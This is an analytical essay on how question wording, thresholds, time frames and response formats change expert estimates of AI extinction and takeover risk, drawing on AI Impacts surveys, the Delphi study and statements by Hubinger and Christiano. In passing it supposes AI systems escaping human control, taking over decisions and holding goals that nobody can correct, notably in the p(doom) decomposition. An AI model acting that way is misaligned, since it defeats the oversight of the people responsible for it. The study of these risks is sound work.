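The Delphi study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it reaches either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss, two thresholds that describe events of very different sizes. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An AI-enabled cyberattack on that scale would count as catastrophic for its financial damage, but it would have to kill at least 500 times as many people to count for its deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute pairs the same $100 billion with 50 deaths instead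 of a million. As Saeri and colleagues describe the Delphi scale, "severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category. They acknowledge that small changes to these thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line, so the count of 18 risks out of 24 could change without any expert changing their mind.

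### How much less is "drastically less"?

Some definitions have no threshold. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, surveyed 44 people who studied long-term questions about AI. He asked them how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was about 40% and the median 30%.

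A reader outside the survey's target group asked whether "drastically less" was relative or absolute. A future that is 99.9% as good as it could have been has lost very little in relative terms. But if humanity could settle billions of galaxies, the missing 0.1% would be enormous in absolute terms. Bensinger replied that the question was about a large relative loss, which was why it included the word "overall". No respondent or reader of the drafts had expressed confusion, but Bensinger accepted that people could have misread the question without noticing the ambiguity.

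The reader then asked how large the loss had to be. Bensinger would count losing 10% of the future's potential as an existential catastrophe. Another commenter pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord, author of a well-known book on existential risk, reserves the term for cases where very little of the potential remains. So someone who expected humanity to lose 40% of its potential because of AI would be predicting an existential catastrophe by Bensinger's standard but not by Ord's. Bensinger said that a new version of the survey would probably specify a percentage.

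Bensinger also had a reasonable defence of the vague wording. If a failure with advanced AI nearly always destroys 98% or more of the future's value, its probability is about the same whether "drastically" means a loss of 50% or 80%. This defence works for respondents who think of AI failure that way, but it doesn't help anyone interpret the answers of those who expect partial losses.

In another survey that year, sent to some of the same organisations, respondents gave an "existential catastrophe" due to AI a mean probability of 23% and a median of 10%. That is lower than Bensinger's result even though the question also covered deliberate misuse. One of the survey's organisers thought that the two outcomes were meant to be much the same, but that Bensinger's wording, "drastically less than it could have been", sounds more likely. The organiser added that some respondents may have taken "existential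 catastrophe" to mean extinction, even though the definition they were given included other outcomes. The wording probably explains only part of the gap, because MIRI staff, whose estimates were unusually high, made up 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named their employer, compared with 2% in the other survey.

### Two warnings in September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces both posts. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All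 Humans'* (2026), Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low and hadn't explained how future ones might wipe out humanity.

Hubinger's outcome is unusually clear, but it still changed in the retelling. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) could refer to the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is higher than the chance that it does so. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that it does so. Maxwell's summary changed "more than 10%" to "10%" and added "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post. Shendruk quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030, which cuts the period from ten years to about four. The 2030 date may have come from Coxon's "end of the decade".

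On 9 September Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of a "meaningful risk" that AI capabilities accelerate rapidly and lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The next day Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented this as support for Hubinger's claim, although Christiano hadn't mentioned Hubinger or used the word "extinction".

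| | Hubinger | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI kills all humans | Humanity permanently loses control of AI |
| Probability and period | Over 10% in ten years | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
| Deaths | Everyone | "Most people could die" if control is lost |

Neither estimate follows from the other. If AI can wipe out humanity only after escaping human control, Christiano's probability of extinction within three years is at most 15%, and could be far lower. In 2023 he thought that roughly half of AI takeovers would kill most people. If he still holds that view, his probability of mass death within three years would be around 7% or 8%, and his probability of extinction would be lower still. Over ten years, his probability of extinction might be above or below Hubinger's 10%.

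Chivers was right that the two share a worry. Both think AI may soon improve itself rapidly, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to make the resulting systems safe. But the claim Christiano endorsed was about losing control, with mass death as a possible result, while a reader of the headline would think it was about everyone dying.

In a lecture in Toronto in November, Christiano put the chance that AI misalignment would stop listeners from living normally within a year at "maybe 20 percent", because they would be dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reported the estimate, but its headline left out the collateral damage. In an interview days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was "more like a 10%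 risk than a 1% risk". The two figures are compatible if about half of the 20% covers disruption without a takeover. It is harder to say whether Christiano had become more worried since giving 4% in September. In ratio terms, 4% is slightly closer to 10% than to 1%, so the November answer could be a looser description of the same belief.

In the same lecture, Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, a remark that became the headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The remark compares AI with heart disease, cancer and everything else that might kill a particular listener. It could be true even if AI were certain never to cause extinction, provided that AI killed enough people.

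### When the difference matters to a decision

If someone's estimates are consistent, their probability can't fall as the definition widens from extinction to the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or of at least a million people. Suppose a government refuses to accept more than a 1% risk of any of these outcomes. If its advisers put extinction above 1%, they don't need to agree on what "catastrophe" means, because the broader outcomes are above 1% too. The same is true if they put even a million deaths below 1%. The definition matters when the limit falls between their estimates for extinction and for a million deaths. It also matters when the limit depends on the outcome, as it usually should, since most people would accept a higher chance of losing $100 billion than of everyone dying.

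Which outcome experts mean matters less when the same measure helps against all of them. Protecting advanced models from theft is worthwhile whether a stolen model would kill a million people or everyone. Christiano wrote in 2023 that it matters whether the chance of everyone literally dying is 10% or 90%. But the difference had little effect on Christiano's own priorities, according to the same piece, because a world run by AI systems that don't care much about humans would be bad either way.

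Other measures work against only one outcome. Shelters and food stocks could help people survive an engineered pandemic, but they would do nothing about a bloodless takeover. An insurer can price a $100 billion loss, but nobody would be left to collect on a policy against extinction. For people who care about future generations, a disaster that kills everybody is also far worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because the remaining 1% could rebuild.

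A definition that covers more than one outcome can hide a tradeoff between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that putting all advanced AI under a single world authority would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 3% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 4%. If both count as existential catastrophes, the total stays at 7% and the policy seems to make no difference, even though someone who thinks extinction is much worse than dictatorship should support it and someone who thinks the reverse should oppose it.

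## What happens when the same question is worded differently

The five studies compared above used different questions and different respondents, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their figures comes from wording. A split-sample experiment avoids this problem by randomly dividing one set of respondents into groups and giving each group a different version of a question. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in knowledge and opinion, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference.

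AI Impacts' 2023 question about prioritising AI safety research gave four examples of such research. Half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, measuring and reducing bias in AI models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the two halves gave practically the same answers, even though the extra example might have raised support among people who care more about fairness than about rogue AI.

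Katja Grace has led these surveys since 2016, with mostly identical questions each time. The 2022 survey had 738 participants. In 2023 the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and offered $50 for taking part. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a 15% response rate. A fourth survey followed in 2024. Grace says its results are "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticisms of the method. In March 2026 the creator of Manifold's prediction market on the results, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still waiting for them.

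### Every task or every occupation

The surveys use two wordings to ask when AI will outperform people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions come with instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

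| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of full automation (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. The questions also confused some people. In 2023, 206 respondents gave lower probabilities for later years, but the probability that an event happens *by* a given year cannot fall as the year gets later. AI Impacts dropped those answers.

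The two definitions differ slightly, but the difference doesn't explain why full automation is forecast to come later than HLMI. A job is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it could come earlier, because some tasks aren't part of any job. Working out which task matters next, as a good manager does, is also a task, so it doesn't make a job more than its tasks.

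*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. The contradiction is between two random groups who should have held much the same beliefs.

Perhaps "task" suggests a test problem with a clear start and finish, while "occupation" suggests a person with a body, colleagues and customers. Some respondents asked about occupations may therefore have thought about when jobs would disappear, despite the instruction not to. Other results from 2023 give some support to this explanation. The date for HLMI came before the dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers, and before the date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which is a single task. Respondents who took "every task" literally should have put HLMI last, so many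 of them were probably picturing typical tasks and not the hardest ones.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that too. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice, followed by jobs in science. Respondents had therefore just thought about the hardest case when they reached "all occupations". The survey didn't ask the HLMI group to name the hardest task. If this difference caused the gap, the later date may be the more carefully considered one.

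Only the HLMI question also told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so someone who fears a world war should give later dates for the automation of occupations. This can't explain much of the gap. Respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the chance rose steadily between those years, it was about 30% by 2037, but they gave full automation only a 10% chance by then. For fear of disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to believe there was a two-in-three chance of a disaster stopping AI research by 2037.

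Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They can't determine it from their design, because the wording, the preceding questions and the assumption about disruption all changed together. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the preceding questions, they would need four groups, two asked about tasks and two about occupations, with only one of each pair given the preceding questions.

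The surveys also include a cleaner test of wording, in which AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of two formats for forecasting the same event. In one format, respondents say in how many years the event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the other, they say how likely it is within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for most events). In 2023, the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away among respondents who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. Both groups read the same description of HLMI, so the difference is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a change in wording that should make no difference. This effect doesn't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because half of the respondents to each question got each format.

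The well-known date of 2047 depends heavily on the survey's design. Using only the first question format would have given a date of about 2040, and using only the second would have given about 2057. That gap of about 17 years is larger than the 13 years by which the date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The move was still real, because both surveys used the same mix of formats and the shift also appears within the first format alone. Surveys like these probably measure changes in researchers' expectations better than they measure the year researchers expect.

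Anyone summarizing the results also has to choose which date to report. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the first announcement of that year's figures, gave the HLMI date and noted that it "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the gap between the two dates as a framing effect of more than 69 years. But it describes HLMI as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a definition from an older survey by other researchers. That definition would make the gap seem unsurprising to readers, since matching a typical worker in most professions is far easier than beating everyone in all of them.

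### Four questions about extinction

In 2023 each respondent also got one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first, the cause was "future AI advances". In the second, it was narrower: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first. Earlier in the survey, everyone had answered a fourth question, in which they assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

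| Version | Respondents | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

These answers look very steady next to the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, partly because they are medians. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can land on only a few values. It was 5% when 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and 10% when 51% did. It would also have been 5% if only a fifth had given 10% or more, as long as most gave at least 5%. The means differ more, at 9% for the "extremely bad" outcome and 16.2% for the first extinction question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

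The second question also got higher answers than the first, although logically it should have got lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction. Deliberate misuse is another. A difference of four percentage points between groups of this size could be chance. But the 2022 survey had the same two medians, 5% and 10%, so the effect may be real, possibly because naming a way for something to happen can make it easier to imagine.

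Grace considers the main result robust because every version of the question had a median answer of at least 5%. If the median researcher sees a 5% chance within a century, the chance over all time must be at least 5%. AI Impacts therefore concludes that the median researcher gives extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance. This fairly describes how researchers answer, although people may not always mean 5% when they write it. The answers also disprove the claim, which Grace says she has often heard, that nobody who works in AI worries about this.

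A split-sample experiment tests only the words that differ between versions, and all three extinction questions included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Researchers may disagree about whether the phrase covers a comfortable life under AI rule, but random assignment puts about the same mix of readings in every group, so their disagreement would not make the three medians differ much. To detect it, AI Impacts would have to vary the phrase, perhaps by asking one group about the death of every human and another about a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive.

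The fourth question does leave the phrase out, and its median was also 5%. The paper takes this as a hint that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were extinction or similar disempowerment. The hint is weak because the median could have stayed at 5% if other differences in the question cancelled out. "Extremely bad" covers more outcomes and the question assumes that HLMI exists, both of which should raise the answers, but having to split 100% among five outcomes probably lowers them.

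Grace accepts much of this. In the same FAQ, she says it isn't clear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that the share may be low because some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments. She also warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary if respondents had other catastrophes in mind. So the robust finding is that researchers take some very bad outcome seriously, but their answers to the four questions don't show which one.

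### Criticism of the surveys and Grace's replies

Some researchers objected to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, said he had read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He thought they were about how much to worry instead of analysing the risks, and he disliked having to assume that HLMI will exist. His objection to that assumption is fair for the fourth question. Somebody who thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will exist, and a 5% chance that it goes extremely badly if it does, would answer 5% but believe the overall risk is 2.5%. But the three extinction questions don't contain that assumption, and their medians were no lower.

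Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. "Disempowerment" has a similar problem, since respondents who have to imagine the scenario themselves may imagine different ones. His objection is less convincing as a reason to think the answers are too high, because the only one of the four versions that named a mechanism, the inability to control AI, had the highest median.

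Others questioned who had answered. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people ignore such emails, as she had. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. This seems to have made little difference to the results, because 59% of those who did respond gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which a higher response rate would not fix.

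Some of the surveys' funding came from groups concerned about existential risk, and critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace's best reply to the second point is that people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of very advanced AI gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Worried people may still have been more likely to respond, but that can't explain the 5% median.

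*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities, as AI Impacts does, treats them as if they could see the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Its own survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, well behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation.

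That 3% is compatible with the 47% who gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about something that is happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted disempowerment (1%) and problems of alignment and control (4%) separately from existential risk, whereas AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together. Questions that don't ask for probabilities can also be ambiguous. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, but the questionnaire didn't define AGI, and the team acknowledges that the answers depend on what each person took the term to mean.

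The two teams' disagreement about response rates is partly verbal. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their survey, while Grace puts it at 4% and contrasts it with her own 15%. Both figures for O'Donovan's survey are correct, because they count different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 completed it (5.3%), and 4,260 remained in the final analysis (4.3%). Grace's 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question. If we count only people who finished, her rate is still much higher, at about 14% against 5%.

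### When "all" became "90%"

Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the effect of wording from a change in opinion when comparing surveys from different years. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. In the 2026 survey that Sandle described, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. Opinion may well have moved, but the two results don't show how far, because AI Impacts asked which pace would make people hopeful and its slowest option was "much slower", with no option to stop.

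The results of a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders are harder to explain by wording, because its question was so close to AI Impacts'. The 59 respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival. They gave human extinction or "permanent human disempowerment" before 2100 a median probability of 25%, five times the usual answer in AI Impacts' surveys. This question had a deadline and didn't mention AI, but the difference in respondents probably matters more. People who had chosen to attend a public event about AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same question as AI Impacts' first version, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

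Three of the safety leaders each answered the same question with a single number, but their comments show how differently even specialists read "disempowerment". One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as we know them were gone. Another put extinction below 10% and permanent disempowerment much higher, but thought such disempowerment might not be bad. The third asked how much control most people have over their lives today.

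To ask when AGI would arrive, the organisers borrowed most of AI Impacts' definition of full automation. Respondents to both surveys had to judge when machines would be able to do jobs better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted them. But AI Impacts asked about all occupations, while the organisers asked about more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The organisers' respondents gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half of the dates for automating all tasks or occupations ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120.

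The new wording alone could have narrowed the range. The date for "all" jobs depends on when machines can do the last one. If two people agree that machines will be able to do 95% of jobs by 2040, but one expects the last job to become automatable in 2060 and the other in 2200, their dates for all jobs will be 140 years apart, though they could give the same year for 90%. The lower threshold still includes some hard cases. One respondent pointed out that more than a tenth of roles need a human-like body, so reaching 90% depends on progress in robotics.

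The choice of people could have narrowed it too. The organisers invited leaders from one community, many of whom share assumptions and read each other's work. People who think AGI is a century away are less likely to make a career of AI safety. More than two years of rapid progress had also passed since the 2023 survey. And the organisers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, the format that had halved the forecast wait for HLMI in AI Impacts' experiment.

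When the results came out, one reader thought the change from "all" to "90%" had reduced the uncertainty by a factor of about ten. Another replied that the two surveys differed mainly in whom they asked. The table shows why we can't tell from the figures which reader was right.

| | All occupations | More than 90% of roles |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 | Not asked |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Not asked | 2033 |

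The dates are 83 years apart, though the comparison is rough because one comes from an averaged curve and the other is a plain median. The wording accounts for 7 of those years if the safety leaders would have said 2040 for all occupations, and 67 if they would have said 2100. Differences in who was asked, the passage of time and other factors account for the rest. It is also unclear how much of the narrower range of answers is due to the wording. The organisers could have measured the wording's effect by using the word "all" in the question for a random half of the 59.

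## What an expert means by a probability

A precisely worded question can still get an ambiguous answer. The ambiguity is easiest to see when people answer in words rather than numbers. Intelligence analysts ran into this problem long before anyone asked for forecasts about AI.

### Words that stand for odds

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering about 65:35 in favour of an attack. The chairman had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording. Their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20, and they had not noticed the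 disagreement while working on the sentence together.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to prevent this. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12. "Probably not" would mean 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take 5. The chart would be a poor fit for AI risk because it has no term for a 15% chance, which falls between the two lowest bands, or for anything between zero and 2%.

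Kent also wanted analysts to use "possible", with no adjective, only for events whose odds they couldn't estimate. Colleagues resisted, some because they liked the flavour of phrases such as "may well", and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. A survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

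The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood these terms as intended. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the report and asked what probability the IPCC meant in each, along with the lowest and highest plausible values.

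Of the 65 volunteers who saw only the sentences, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%. Of another 67 who could click a button to see the panel's definitions, 6% gave such a range. For "very unlikely", about half of each group gave a range entirely outside the panel's. Readers consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel's definitions. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the average reading of "very likely" in Budescu's research was 62%. Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same tendency in samples from 24 countries (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*).

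Budescu recommends printing the numerical range beside the probability word every time the word is used. Budescu (2016) also proposed that the panel let its authors narrow the range when the evidence justifies it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

Surveys and statements about AI still describe probabilities in words, without giving numbers. The AAAI's survey about scaling uses "unlikely", which can mean up to 33% on the IPCC's scale and up to 40% on Kent's. Christiano's "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI would be even harder to interpret if he hadn't also given numbers.

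### By when, and given what

Numbers avoid this problem, but people often leave out the conditions attached to them. Suppose two people think AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. If one adds up the risk to 2100 and the other adds it up over a thousand years, the first will say about 7% and the second about 63%.

Asking about a longer period can also bring the estimates of people who disagree closer together. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups said 40% and 30%. Some of the change must come from the broader outcomes, but much of the disagreement seems to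 have been about timing.

Another common omission is whether the number assumes that advanced AI will exist. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make this explicit by splitting p(doom) into four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step has happened:

1. *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the chosen period.
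2. *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
3. *p*₃ is the chance that, having taken over, it has goals that conflict with human flourishing.
4. *p*₄ is the chance that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

There are two routes to doom. Either the AI's goals are bad from the start, or they are good at first but go wrong and can't be corrected. Adding the two gives

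p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Suppose two experts both put all four probabilities at 50%. The first route then has a 12.5% chance and the second 6.25%, so an expert who includes every factor reports about 19%. The other expert takes "p(doom)" to mean the risk once transformative AI exists, so that expert leaves out *p*₁ and reports 37.5%. Their figures differ only because they mean different things by "p(doom)". The second expert's figure is always 1/*p*₁ times the first's, so it would be five times as high if both gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving.

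The reverse can happen too. The values in the first four columns of this table are Growiec and Prettner's own illustrations. They say they know of no study that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | p(doom) | p(doom) if transformative AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 2% |

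People with the views in the top two rows would give almost the same p(doom) today. But if transformative AI arrived tomorrow, someone who had given it a 50% chance of arriving in the period would double their estimate, while someone who had been certain of it wouldn't change theirs. They would also want different things now, since only the first would think it feasible to delay transformative AI past the end of the period.

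The formula counts only doom that follows an AI takeover, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. Someone who mainly fears AI-designed viruses could put *p*₂ near zero and still have a high p(doom).

Even careful writers can lose track of the conditions attached to an estimate. Growiec and Prettner say that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century, then list Christiano among experts who put it at about 50%. Christiano's closest estimate from 2023 was the 46% mentioned earlier, which covers permanent damage of any kind within ten years of powerful AI being built. If they meant that figure, their description changes both the outcome and the condition.

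Experts also make different assumptions about how much safety work will be done. An expert might put the risk at 30% if nobody does more about safety and 4% if governments and companies make a serious effort, and think the two scenarios equally likely. That expert could report 30% as a warning, 4% as an argument for funding, or 17% as a forecast. The Delphi panel's 10% threshold applied to a future without new measures, so someone who expects strong measures could accept the panel's figures and still be fairly optimistic. A low forecast is also hard to interpret, because it may come from someone who finds the danger so obvious that they expect the world to deal with it.

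### Very small chances

AI Impacts' surveys repeatedly found that the median researcher gives extinction or something similar a 5% chance. One objection is that people who rarely work with small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean something like one in a million. Grace gives several replies in AI Impacts' FAQ. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number should choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they meant tiny numbers too. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's, though more thought would probably correct a mistake of this sort.

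Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% probably stand for much smaller chances, but this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. I find the argument about whole numbers convincing, and it rules out rounding. But some people may still use percentages the way others use words, with "5%" meaning "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it" and "50%" meaning "I have no idea". They would give higher numbers to outcomes they think are more likely, but the numbers wouldn't match how likely they think those outcomes are.

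An experiment with members of the public gives some reason to worry about this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to make the same forecasts as participants in its 2022 tournament. The graduates' median forecast was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These forecasts fell between those of the tournament's experts and its superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

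The researchers then went back to the same pool of people with a different question format. They listed up to ten events with their probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked respondents to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
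| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The format and the examples changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. These people may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else mentioned. If so, their answers depended more on the list than on how likely they thought extinction was.

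The lower answers aren't obviously better. An asteroid of the size that wiped out the dinosaurs hits the Earth very roughly once in 100 million years, which is about a 1-in-1.3-million chance over 75 years. The risk from asteroids alone would make a total extinction risk of 1 in 15 million too low, unless humanity had a better than nine-in-ten chance of surviving such an impact. Grace makes the more general point that nobody has shown the second format to be more reliable, and that the effect has been seen only once.

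Karger thinks very intelligent people can be badly calibrated about unlikely events, and gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When asked for her p(doom), Khan said she was optimistic and then gave a figure of perhaps 15%. By September 2024, Karger's team hadn't tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. Their answers probably wouldn't change by a factor of 600,000, since many of them already had settled views. But even a tenfold drop would turn the AI experts' 3% into 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

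Other research also suggests that format matters. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "a 5% chance" less alarming than "1 in 20 people". Someone trying to express a particular level of worry might therefore give a higher number as a percentage than as odds. The effect in the extinction survey was in the same direction but much larger.

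Specialists also have trouble with the formats used for giving probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes experts on oesophageal cancer who were uncomfortable marking probabilities on a line from 0 to 1, and seemed to space their marks to look neat. Asking them to imagine a hundred patients with particular characteristics worked no better, because the disease was so rare that they struggled to picture that many. An AI researcher asked to imagine a hundred futures has even less experience to draw on.

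The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that practised forecasters gained most from precise numbers when the chances were very small. So when a skilled forecaster says 2% rather than 5%, the difference is usually meaningful, at least for the kinds of events Friedman studied. Karger's colleagues are testing formats on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning, and early results suggest that some formats produce more accurate answers.

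### Lohn's die

Even when the conditions and the format are clear, people may have different kinds of probability in mind. Frequentist statistics treats a probability as how often something would happen over many repetitions, while Bayesian statistics treats it as a degree of belief. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) points out that the climate panel uses both kinds of statistics to calculate its likelihoods, so neither interpretation fits all of them.

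Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters can't estimate the probability of extinction from past events, because those events are too different, or derive it from a theory, because no adequate theory exists. They conclude that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers. Lohn has a similar worry but proposes asking experts for more numbers, to separate what they think is random from what they don't know.

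Lohn's illustration is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? There are three reasonable answers:

- You know of one star among six faces, so the evidence in favour amounts to 1/6. Lohn calls this **Belief**.
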